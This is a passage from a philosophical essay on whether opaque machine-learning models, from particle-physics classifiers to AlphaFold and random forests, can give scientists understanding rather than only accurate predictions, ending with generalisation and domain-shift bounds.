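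Spencer Chang and colleagues studied only what a network had learned. Their network had to recognise signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated data. They removed the information about one physical quantity at a time and measured how much worse the network did. In one version of the task, it did no better than guessing once they had removed the information about both the particle's mass and a quantity related to the angles at which its products fly apart. They found out what the network relied on without examining its weights.

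Scientists already knew the first kind of opacity from computer simulations, which can be far too complicated for anyone to follow. But people write a climate simulation from their ideas about air, water and heat, so the program contains whatever connects its starting values to its results. In deep learning, a network finds useful features in the data that nobody put into the program, so Boge thinks the second kind of opacity is new to deep learning.

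His main evidence comes from a 2014 study in which Pierre Baldi and colleagues tested several methods on simulated particle collisions. Some inputs were close to the raw measurements, such as a particle's momentum. Others were quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Older methods did much worse without the calculated quantities, but a deep network did almost as well, so it had apparently learned something equivalent from the other inputs.

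This kind of opacity may be new to scientific models but not to science. Kuhn's Johnny can tell swans from geese without being able to say what he has learned, but his father already has the concept of a swan. Baldi and colleagues were in the father's position, since physicists had defined the calculated quantities beforehand. Boge worries about cases where nobody has the relevant concept. A network trained without labels might flag something unexpected that physicists could understand only after a change in their ideas as great as the one that led to quantum theory.

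Malone reports in *AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 feature in Physics World, that physicists have not yet found any new particles by using networks to look for unusual collisions. In 2024, one such search by the ATLAS collaboration at the particle physics laboratory CERN found no significant departure from accepted theory.

The argument from opacity runs as follows.

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model only if they know what it is about the phenomenon that makes the model succeed.
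2. Fitting the model does not tell them this.
3. *Open to test:* when a model has picked up something new, scientists cannot afterwards work out what it is.

Therefore, scientists cannot use a black-box model to understand the new things it has picked up.

Boge would allow exceptions to the testable premise. He thinks scientists can sometimes learn a model's method and apply it themselves, or build a separate, explanatory model that gives the same outputs. He also accepts that they may gain something directly from the outputs, but agrees with Räz and Beisbart that this is at most a weak objectual understanding. He therefore argues only that discovery could far outpace understanding.

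### A version from neuroscience

Both arguments appear in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter. Its example of a good theory is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's account of the nerve impulse, in which sodium rushes into the cell and potassium leaves more slowly. Their equations, which have only four variables, give the shape of the impulse, and a researcher can also run through the process mentally. The essay attributes the feeling of understanding to this ability, much as de Regt tests a theory by whether scientists can see its consequences without calculating.

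Neuroscientists now train large networks on recordings from many neurons at once. A network can hold far more than a person can, so it need not find a short description. Researchers who could not understand the brain may find that they "can't understand the model of the brain either". According to an essay in The Transmitter, short theories also apply more widely. Psychologists first used drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it triggers a decision, to describe people's choices. The same models later explained the activity of single neurons. As evidence that networks lack this kind of generality, the essay cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, whose network forecast simulated orbits accurately without having found Newton's law of gravity.

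However, a law can be short and still explain nothing, like Bode's law, which is shorter than Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. The essay also claims that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy, but this leaves out Kepler's great improvement in between.

The United States spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment. The Transmitter infers from this gap that the public pays for useful results and would probably be content to get them without understanding, which most sceptical writing admits less openly. If so, sceptics need to show that understanding lets people do things that accurate outputs alone do not.

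### First replies

One reply to the argument from reach is that human theories begin from data too. Deutsch holds instead that scientists guess their theories and use observations to choose between them. He says a person could study the dots in the night sky for many lifetimes without learning that they are distant suns. But training also begins with a guess, the random initial weights, and uses data to correct it. Deutsch also holds that an explanation's reach depends on its content, not on how its creator arrived at it. By that standard, knowing that a function came from fitting does not settle how far it will hold.

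An example from Habaraduwa supports this reply, although Habaraduwa uses it to argue the opposite. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi tracked the newly discovered asteroid Ceres along a small part of its path before losing it in the Sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an orbit with six adjustable numbers to the observations and calculated where Ceres would reappear. Habaraduwa contrasts this forecasting tool with Kepler's explanation of how planets move. But Gauss could predict so far beyond the data because Kepler's laws gave him the form of the orbit. The argument from reach is therefore strongest against models that can fit almost anything, unless their inductive bias constrains them as Kepler's laws constrained Gauss's fit.

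A theory that people can follow may also lack a well-supported mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted parts of their equations to recordings, and they warned in 1952 that the equations' success was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind.

Many people answer the argument from opacity by pointing out that scientists already rely on simulations and instruments they cannot follow in detail. In the search for the Higgs boson in the early 2010s, for example, physicists at CERN used machine learning to separate rare Higgs decays from more common events that look similar. Malone reports that they would otherwise have needed 15% to 125% more data for the same sensitivity. They could understand what they had found without understanding the sorting program, because they already had a theory of what a Higgs boson was and how it should decay. Opacity is a much greater obstacle when scientists have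 no such theory.

Other replies concern trust more than understanding. The theoretical physicist David Sutherland told Malone that being able to reproduce a model's results matters more than being able to interpret them. Boge likewise accepts Durán and Formanek's view that thorough testing can justify believing an opaque model's outputs. But a sceptic can agree with both points, since scientists may still have no idea why a well-tested output is true.

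Kaiser and colleagues point out that human theorists are opaque too. Readers can understand a scientist's theory without knowing how the scientist's brain produced it. The argument therefore would not apply to an AI system that produced a theory people could understand, however obscure the system's workings. The argument is harder to answer for a model that returns only numbers, though Sullivan argues that even such a model can provide understanding if enough evidence connects it to the phenomenon.

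## The view that evidence about the world, not transparency, is what matters

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, is what limits understanding. She rejects the assumption behind the argument from opacity, that scientists must understand a model before they can understand anything else with it. She argues that a largely opaque model can help people understand why things happen, and that people can follow every step of a model without learning this.

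Her first example is a model that anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a town could become racially segregated through individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and the moves continue until every coin can stay. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin with eight neighbours stays if only three of them are of its own kind.

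Schelling's model offers a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation is an account of what does produce it, and that requires evidence that people in real towns move because of their preferences about neighbors. Nobody had such evidence when Schelling published, so Sullivan holds that his model did not yet explain segregation in any actual town. About twenty years later, W. A. V. Clark found limited evidence that these preferences are one real cause of segregation. The model was equally transparent before and after that finding. If researchers had instead traced all segregation to institutional racism, the model would have explained none of it.

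### What can stay hidden

Schelling's case suggests that transparency is not enough for understanding, and Sullivan also argues that much of it is unnecessary. Suppose a climate model uses factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program might keep a running total as it multiplies, while another sets up the chain of multiplications and then works back through it. A climate scientist can explain a weather pattern without knowing which program the model uses. In the same way, nobody needs to trace the path of each coin to see how Schelling's preferences divide the board. Sullivan calls such gaps in knowledge implementation black boxes.

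She accepts that people could hardly use Schelling's model to explain anything if they knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. But she denies that neural networks are this opaque. The people who build a network know how they trained and tested it, and can find out roughly what it relies on. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It can show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

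Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. In tests on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, it improved accuracy by 15%, but it had trouble forecasting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected the reason was that doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a patient's record does little to predict who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Its outputs therefore do not explain why people fall ill, but they do suggest correlations to investigate through clinical trials or long-term studies. She thinks these studies would improve understanding more than examining the network's weights more closely.

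### Two classifiers

Sullivan compares two image classifiers that work in much the same way and are about equally opaque, to separate the effect of evidence from that of opacity. One, from Andre Esteva and colleagues, distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, and they reported that it outperformed dermatologists. The other, from Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

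Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, and they rely on it when deciding whether to take a biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks the melanoma classifier can help a doctor understand, and explain to a patient, why a particular mole needs one. It may also find new visual patterns for researchers to investigate. Its makers trained it mainly on white skin, so these benefits apply only to some patients.

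Wang and Kosinski hoped to support a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation, and that gay people should therefore have facial features less typical of their sex. But many of the features their network used came from grooming or from how people pose for dating profiles, which have no connection with hormones before birth. Sullivan also cites independent evidence against the theory. The network's accuracy therefore shows that these photographs contain clues to people's orientation, but does not help explain the origins of sexual orientation. She adds that if other research had established a link between facial features and those origins, the same opaque network could have helped explain them.

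The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity does not, because the two networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show what a more transparent one would add. The researchers also found out how weak the link was partly by reducing the network's opacity. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) reports that they used saliency maps to discover that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyles.

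### Resemblance and stakes

Sullivan has since taken up a more basic objection, that networks cannot help people understand the world because they do not represent it. Nothing inside the melanoma classifier looks like skin, and even its input is a shrunken photograph turned into numbers. She replies that Schelling's board does not resemble a town either, since moving is free and all that matters is who the neighbours are. She draws on the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model represents something if people have a key for turning facts about the model into true claims about its target. For example, people can learn as much about a face from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary one, if they know the colours are inverted. Sullivan admits that people may lack such a key for a particular network, and that opacity might then start to matter.

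*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that scientists who use generic networks do not usually do the interpretive work that would make those networks represent anything. But it allows that a network can represent its target if scientists used theory to design its architecture.

Sullivan also gives transparency a larger role in her work on inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis. She argues that when the potential harm is greater, scientists need more evidence from outside the model that the patterns it found hold in the world. They also need better evidence that the patterns they extract from the model are the ones it uses. Sullivan demands more of both kinds of evidence for the face classifier than for the melanoma classifier, because people have used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics. She thinks present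 methods of looking inside networks may be adequate when little is at stake but inadequate when the stakes are high.

This is a substantial concession, because checking whether an extracted pattern is the one a network uses requires learning something about how the network works. The check also matters apart from the stakes, since a scientist who cared only about whether the hormone theory was true would still want to know whether the network had used bone structure or lipstick.

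### The demand for an actual explanation

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that link uncertainty limits understanding but argue that opacity limits it too. According to Justin (2024) in *Deep Learning in Science*, they find that the networks in Sullivan's examples give accurate outputs, may provide how-possibly explanations, and suggest directions for research. They think all three contribute to understanding, but that explanatory understanding requires something close to a how-actually explanation.

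They doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation of disease, because it shows only that schizophrenia can be forecast from medical records, not what might cause it. Schelling's model, by contrast, identifies a possible cause of segregation.

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. People who do not know how a program computes factorials still know what it computes, because a short definition gives the answer for every number. No such definition exists for recognising handwritten digits. Even black-and-white images of only 28 × 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶. People have labelled only a tiny fraction of them, and the function that a trained network computes is too complicated to state in a useful way. Its users therefore do not fully know what the network computes or how it does so.

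Scientists do not fully understand why neural networks succeed on new cases. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images and found that networks could learn to reproduce them. The networks must have memorised these labels, since there was no pattern to find. Yet networks of the same design do well on new images after training on the correct labels, and the standard theories of learning could not explain the difference. Räz and Beisbart argue that when scientists do not know why a network succeeds, they cannot rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons.

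Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, discusses a network that was very accurate at estimating which pneumonia patients were likely to die but classified patients with asthma as low risk. They were at low risk only because hospitals already had treatment plans for them, so a doctor who gave them less care because of this classification could have put them in danger. Sullivan treats this as a problem with the link between the network and the world, since the network had found a real pattern but not the one doctors needed. Räz and Beisbart argue that finding out which features a network combines, and how, is part of understanding the network itself. They conclude that reducing link uncertainty and understanding a model usually go together. The pneumonia case supports this conclusion, since doctors could not have spotted the danger without learning how the network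 used asthma in its predictions.

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) takes the reply further by asking what a scientist would need in order to understand an event from a single output of a network. His conditions, which resemble Baumberger's, are a roughly correct explanation, good reasons to accept it and the ability to reason with it.

Beisbart applies this to networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather using almost no meteorology. If f is the function that training produced, the reasoning behind a forecast is roughly as follows.

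1. The weather is now in state x.
2. Later weather depends on present weather in the way that f specifies.
3. Therefore, the later weather will be f(x).

A conventional computer forecast has the same outline, but its programmers built f from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and explain many things besides the weather. The trained function may also contain a law or a mechanism, but its users do not know whether it does. Even if they have reason to believe it contains an explanation, they cannot use that explanation in their own reasoning without knowing what it is.

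More evidence that the forecasts are accurate would not solve this problem. A network could track every correlation in the weather, making link uncertainty very low, and its users would still have no explanation of a storm. Beisbart suspects that when scientists do know a network contains an explanation, it is because they put much of it there. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out". For example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues found Newton's law of gravitation in a network trained on the orbits of planets, but they had built two of Newton's laws of motion into its design.

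Sullivan's best answer, from work with Insa Lawler, is that a model can lead scientists to an explanation without containing one. Scientists then support that explanation with evidence from elsewhere. Sullivan holds that they must always know what task the model performs, but how much more they need to know depends on what it takes to establish the link between the model and the phenomenon in each case. On this view, it is a mistake to examine only a single output, because scientists can run a model many times and combine the results with other research.

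Beisbart accepts that this can work. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger, for example, used a model made of many decision trees to study global temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included human influences on the climate, but not when they left them out. This supports the conclusion that people caused at least part of the warming. The inference is sound only if the model tracks the relationship correctly and no hidden cause changes along with the human influences, so scientists must already know a good deal about the climate. But they do not need to know the model's inner workings in detail, which supports Sullivan's view.

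A critic could still say that the understanding comes from the other research and that the model merely prompted it. Sullivan replies that Schelling's model continues to explain segregation after researchers have confirmed that the preferences exist. This is convincing for Schelling's model, because evidence that people have such mild preferences does not by itself show how they can divide a whole town, and anyone can see that happen on the board. The reply is less convincing for Deep Patient, because even if trials confirmed every correlation the network found, doctors could not follow the steps from a patient's record to a disease. Knowing which parts of the record the network used would help, but even a reliable model and a faithful account of what it uses may not reveal the mechanism.

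### A network that stands in for known physics

Sullivan's position is most plausible when a network replaces a calculation that scientists already understand. Cosmologists simulate matter moving under gravity to interpret observations of the universe's large-scale structure. As these observations have become more precise, the simulations have come to require an impractical amount of computation, so cosmologists have trained networks on simulation results and used them to estimate what further simulations would show. Meskhidze argues in *Can machine learning provide understanding?* that these networks should not count as black boxes in this context and can provide scientific understanding.

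Beisbart describes one such network, which takes numbers that characterise the universe as a whole and returns features of how matter is distributed in it. By running it many times, cosmologists can learn which values would produce the universe they observe. The comparison with factorials, which fails for handwritten digits, works well here because the simulation defines the right answer for every input, so cosmologists can check the network by running the simulation for a few new inputs. The theory of gravity behind the simulation explains why matter clumps together, and the network only reduces the computation needed to work out the theory's consequences.

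A network trained on simulations inherits any mistakes in their physics and may fail outside the range of its training examples. The climate network, which was also a substitute for known physics, failed once the sea grew too warm. *Beyond Classification and Prediction* (Meskhidze, 2024) reports that many still see opacity as a major obstacle to the scientific use of machine learning in astrophysics and cosmology. One response is to build physical laws into the learning algorithms.

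### Networks that only suggest hypotheses

Opacity may also be harmless when scientists use a network only to decide what to investigate. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, bases this claim on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are correct. If a chemist got an idea from a dream and experiments confirmed it, it would not matter that nobody could explain the dream.

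Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians classify knots by quantities that stay the same when you bend or stretch the loop without cutting it. Some of these quantities are geometric, and others, such as a whole number called the signature, are algebraic. Mathematicians had thought the two kinds might be connected but had no clear idea how.

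A team including researchers from DeepMind trained a network to work out a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. Guessing would have given the right answer about 25% of the time, but the network was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that there was a connection to find. The team then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric quantity. Three stood out, namely the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ and another number, λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

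slope = Re(λ/μ)

The mathematicians conjectured that a knot's slope and signature were closely related, found counterexamples to their first version, and then proved a corrected one. The proof does not rely on the neural network, so the theorem would hold even if the network had been badly wrong.

The case supports Duede's claim that opacity need not weaken the justification of a result. Opacity may still matter to discovery, though, because the mathematicians relied on finding out which quantities most influenced the network's output. Their understanding of the connection also came from the proof, which they could follow.

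Duede thinks opacity does become a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, and gives protein structures as an example. He holds that success on held-out data usually doesn't meet the standard of justification in most disciplines. Beisbart's *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* is less strict, and holds that AlphaFold 2's record is enough to justify believing the next structure it predicts. When much depends on a single structure, biologists can treat it as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory. They cannot do that for 200 million structures, so they have to accept most of them based on AlphaFold's record or do without them.

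## The view that accurate forecasts are enough

Biologists who accept a protein structure because of AlphaFold's record are doing what instrumentalists think scientists have always done. Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool for predicting what people can observe, and they treat its account of what lies behind the observations as optional. The history of physics gives this view some support. Fresnel's followers thought of light as a wave in the ether, a substance that filled all space. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his method of calculating diffraction fringes. Engineers still use Newton's law of gravity, although general relativity has replaced Newton's force with curved spacetime.

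An instrumentalist can then ask why a model needs to show how a system works at all. Some systems may have no accurate description short enough for a person to grasp. For those systems, anyone who insists on a graspable description will have to accept a less accurate model because it is easier to think about.

### Two cultures of statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that nature produces the data by some fairly simple random process, such as a weighted sum of measurements plus noise, and estimate the weights. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that accurately predicts cases that weren't used to fit it. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought this was a mistake.

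Data modellers prize models that people can read. Breiman objected that a fitted model's weights describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. Suppose a statistician has 30 measurements and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest but give different pictures of which measurements matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses agree on the facts but tell different stories. All of these formulas are easy to read, so readability is not a reason to believe any one of them.

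Breiman's best example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that every patient would survive would be wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, a standard data model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, had an error rate of 17.4% with all 19 measurements. A random forest, in which many decision trees, each grown with some randomness, vote on the answer, had an error rate of 12.3%. Nobody can follow the combined votes of a hundred trees, although a single tree is easy to follow.

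Breiman then tested which measurements the forest relied on by shuffling each one's values among held-out patients and recording how much the error rose. Two measurements stood out, and the forest could reach an error rate of 14.3% with either one alone. The weights in the logistic regression pointed to two different measurements, and a regression using only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than assuming everyone would live. The opaque model had given better information about the patients than the readable one, and Breiman concluded that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information".

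This is good evidence that a readable model can mislead, but it doesn't show that accurate outputs are all science needs. Breiman also wanted information about the underlying mechanism, and he treated a model's accuracy as a sign of how far to trust that information. The forest also doesn't identify causes. The two measurements it ranks highest rise and fall together, and both might be symptoms of whatever kills the patients, so a doctor choosing a treatment needs a causal model. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalls thinking that Breiman wanted to separate models that describe data from causal models of how the data arise, though Breiman did not use the word "cause".

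The statistician Brad Efron, replying to Breiman in the same journal, objected that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". He accepted that any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly is good enough for a post office, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis patients had also wanted to understand the disease. Breiman correctly answered that physicists did not reject general relativity for being harder to understand than Newton's theory. But a random forest doesn't explain hepatitis in the way that general relativity explains what gravity is.

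### Science without theories

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made the popular case for this view in a 2008 article, "The End of Theory", whose subtitle declared the scientific method obsolete. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, identifies the article as the source of the promise that, with enough data, the numbers can "speak for themselves".

In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker defend the idea more carefully. They argue that any aim of science beyond prediction alone must add something of value that accurate outputs do not. By this test, several familiar arguments for theories are weaker than they look.

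One argument for theories is that they save work. Someone who has discovered the force that holds our solar system together can apply it at once to planets around another star. The instrumentalist replies that people only need the right outputs for those planets, and any model that gives them will do. Another argument is that a theory describes what could and could not happen, as well as what does. The instrumentalist replies that this helps people make forecasts, but they don't need that help if they already have a model that makes them. A third argument is that theories unify, as when relativity brought mechanics and electromagnetism together. The reply is that a sufficiently good model would return the right outputs for both. On this view, a preference for theories may be no more than "an affectation or cultural habit".

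Hooker and Hooker also imagine a Newton who could not work out the law of gravity but could train a model on astronomical data. The model might represent gravity as a complicated set of numerical relationships that would take hundreds of pages to print. No person could use them, but the machine could, and a Martian might find them intelligible. If so, whether a theory of gravity is intelligible may depend more on human minds than on gravity.

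In this example, an instrumentalist content with the hundreds of pages would have had no reason to look for Newton's law, which fits on one line. The case for prediction alone is stronger for systems such as protein folding, where nobody has found a short law despite long searching.

The replies about other stars and unification share the weakness of assuming a model that already returns the right outputs. Hooker and Hooker say that they presume no limit on what machine learning can do. But a function trained on our planets has no data from another star. Whether it is right about that star's planets depends on whether it has learned something like gravity, which is the point in dispute.

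In the end Hooker and Hooker side with realism, the view that science should describe what the world is like beneath the observations. Their main reason is that people value knowing this for its own sake. They also doubt that machine learning can handle bifurcations, where a small change in conditions switches a system to a different kind of behavior. Computers round numbers, they argue, and the rounding could hide the small change. But a simulation built from known equations also rounds numbers, so this doubt favors theories less than it seems to.

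### Could the trained model be the theory?

Scientists can keep the accuracy of black-box models without giving up theories if they count the trained model itself as a theory. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi has argued that ChatGPT's abilities make it a theory of language. On this view, the network's weights are the account of how English works, so a linguist does not also need a short grammar.

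*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) rejects the argument. It objects that other researchers cannot reproduce a company's private model, that nobody understands how such models work, and that Ptolemy's epicycles were fairly accurate but wrong. The first objection does not apply to a model whose makers publish its weights, data and training code. The comparison with Ptolemy shows that a theory can predict accurately and still be false, but Ptolemy's system was still a theory, and it implied a claim about the phases of Venus that Galileo could refute.

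The objection about understanding is more serious. A language model predicts likely continuations of a text, and researchers can accept that it does this well without accepting any claim about, for example, how children learn grammar or which kinds of language could not exist. They might arrive at such claims by studying the model's weights, but they would have to state them, and those statements rather than the model would be the theory.

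Norelli, Votsis and Williamson defend a more modest version in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*. They argue that models count as theories if they represent, generalise and explain, and that some trained models do this on a small scale, as Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom did. One of their examples is a network that won a 2017 competition to detect lung cancer in scans. Doctors had treated the size of a nodule, a small growth in the lung, as the main sign of malignancy. The network could still tell the two kinds apart in a set of scans where malignant and benign nodules had the same sizes, so some other feature, such as texture or shape, must also help indicate whether a nodule is malignant.

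Norelli and colleagues admit that the network is a black box and explains only "in a minimal sense". Even that may overstate what it explains. The scans with matched sizes showed something about how to recognise cancer, but nothing about why a nodule becomes malignant. Also, the result was informative because people already had a hypothesis about size and used the network to test it, comparing groups in which size could not help.

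### How theory gets into a trained model

Andrews challenges a premise that Anderson shares with sceptics such as Boge and Srećković, that machine learning works without theory. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any knowledge or concepts that researchers bring to their subject, and argues that no one can generalise from data without it. Part of the support comes from David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems. In a simple case, a model must answer yes or no about k cases it has not seen. There are

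2ᵏ

possible sets of correct answers, and the training data rule out none of them. For any one case, half of these sets contain a yes and half a no. Averaged over all the sets, then, every learning method gets exactly half its answers right, however well it fitted the training data. A method can do better only if its assumptions suit the world it is in.

This proves that learning requires assumptions, but it doesn't prove that they must come from biology or physics. For example, a programmer can build into a model the assumption that similar inputs usually have similar labels, without knowing what the inputs are.

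Andrews therefore also relies on two cases. The successful one is AlphaFold 2, whose developers used knowledge of proteins at every stage. They gave it sets of related proteins from many species, because two distant amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded chain. They designed the network's layers for this kind of evidence, and during training they penalised structures that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

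The failure comes from research on which genes are active in single cells. The data can cover thousands of genes in millions of cells, and biologists often compress them into a flat, coloured plot, then look for clusters. Supporters say the method is free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape. They could not recover the shape from the plot, which also contained groupings that were not in the original.

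However, the two cases differ in more than their use of theory. AlphaFold's developers had thousands of measured structures to train it on and an independent contest to test it in. Biologists compressing gene data usually have no correct answer to compare with their plot. The lack of a check could explain the failure just as well as the lack of theory does.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, separate building a model from using it. They agree that nobody can use a model in science without knowledge of the subject, but hold that people can build an accurate one without any. They contrast this with a standard model of epidemics, in which S, I and R can stand for the fractions of a population that are susceptible, infected, and recovered or dead:

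dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The data determine only β, which governs how fast the infection spreads, and γ, the rate at which infected people recover or die. Everything else in the model comes from ideas about contagion, and without them there would be no model to fit. By contrast, an engineer could take a network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. Older programs for brain scans used features that experts had chosen, such as the thickness of the cortex, whereas newer networks learn their features from the pixels.

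Termine and colleagues accept that AlphaFold's makers used theory, but deny that building a model requires it. They also accept that theory enters every model through its data, because the people who compile a database sort its contents by the concepts of their field. They call this "theory-infection" and do not count it as part of building the model, partly because different people usually compile the data and build the model. That is a fair description of the engineer's work, but it does not support Anderson's position, because a science that uses doctors' diagnoses as labels still depends on medical theory, even if the model's builders did not write the labels.

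Breiman's consulting work supports the same conclusion. In the 1970s he built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. It was right about 95% of the time. But the tree used yes-or-no questions, and Breiman had based 1,500 of them on research into the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum. A modern network might learn to find those marks without such questions, as the network trained by Baldi and colleagues apparently learned the quantities that physicists used to calculate by hand. Someone would still have to know that chlorine is an element, that many toxic compounds contain it, and which compounds in the training data contain it.

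Scientists may now need less theory about their subject to build an accurate model, though they will always need some. Andrews would reject the word "less", arguing that all induction needs both theory and data and that it makes no sense to speak of more or less of either. But we can compare the tasks that require expert knowledge now with those that used to, and choosing features often no longer does.

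### Accuracy as the only defence

Termine and colleagues mean accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. They mention other researchers who think that knowledge of the subject can make models more reliable outside that distribution. The statistician David Cox accepted that a black box might be best for forecasting floods a short time ahead, but said that people often need forecasts for conditions quite unlike those in the data. His examples were how variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would spread in Britain, and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox argued that the further a question lies from the data, the more tentative the answer must be without some understanding of the process. Breiman conceded most to his critics on this point. He replied, "I agree", and recommended adding "scientific common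 sense and subject-matter knowledge" when data are too scarce to support a forecast.

This is a large concession for anyone who thinks accurate forecasts are enough. Copernicus's system survived the missing phases of Venus because astronomers had other reasons to take it seriously. If a model trusted only for its accuracy fails in new conditions, its users have no other reason to trust it, and its past record doesn't show which parts to keep. They can retrain it once they have new data, but Cox's questions needed answers before those data existed.

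Instrumentalists can reply that theories also fail in new conditions, as Newton's did for Mercury's orbit. Their position then depends on whether trained models fail in such conditions more often than theories do, and with less warning.

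## What it means to go beyond the training data

People often object that trained models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between known cases, while a theory can predict cases beyond them. Whether this is true depends on what "between" means, a word researchers use in at least three ways, and on what anyone can promise about a model's accuracy on new cases.

### What a test score guarantees

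Suppose that every training example, an input x with its label y, is an independent draw from a distribution P. A model f is useful if its average loss over the whole of P is small:

R_P(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody has the whole of P, so training minimises the average loss on the n examples at hand. Held-out data show how close the two averages are. Count the loss as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and test the finished model on m examples from P that played no part in building it. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

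|error on the m examples − R_P(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 test examples and δ at 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.014. If the model gets 3% of the test examples wrong, we can be 95% confident that it gets less than 4.4% of P wrong, however opaque the model is.

Error on the training examples is weaker evidence. In the standard result, which Tian (2024) sets out in *Lecture 2*, the trained model does worse than the best function in its class by at most a constant times √(V/n). Here n is the number of training examples, and V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A network that can memorise shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did, has a V at least comparable to n, so the result puts almost no limit on how much worse it does than the best function.

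### When the data come from somewhere else

In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) call success on further data from P, the distribution the training data came from, "generalisation". They reserve "extrapolation" for success on data that differ fundamentally from the training data, and say scientists expect a good model to extrapolate.

Let Q be the distribution of the new cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse a classifier trained on P can do on Q. One of their examples is a spam filter that engineers train on many people's email and then give to a new user. For any classifier h in a class H,

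ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) are the fractions of cases that h gets wrong under P and under Q. Testing on held-out data estimates ε_P(h).

The term d(P, Q) measures how different the two sources are for classifiers of this kind. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. An engineer can estimate d without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell the new user's email from the old email. The better that classifier does, the larger d is.

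The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can achieve. If the new user regards newsletters as spam and the old users did not, no single filter can classify newsletters correctly for all of them, and λ is large. Estimating λ requires labels from Q, which do not exist when a scientist is asking about conditions that nobody has observed.

The bound is useful for small changes. But suppose a classifier has learned from inputs between −1 and 1 and must now work between 2 and 3. A flexible class of classifiers contains pairs that agree everywhere in the old range and disagree everywhere in the new one. Then d takes its largest value, 2, and the upper bound on the error is 100% or more, which any classifier satisfies.

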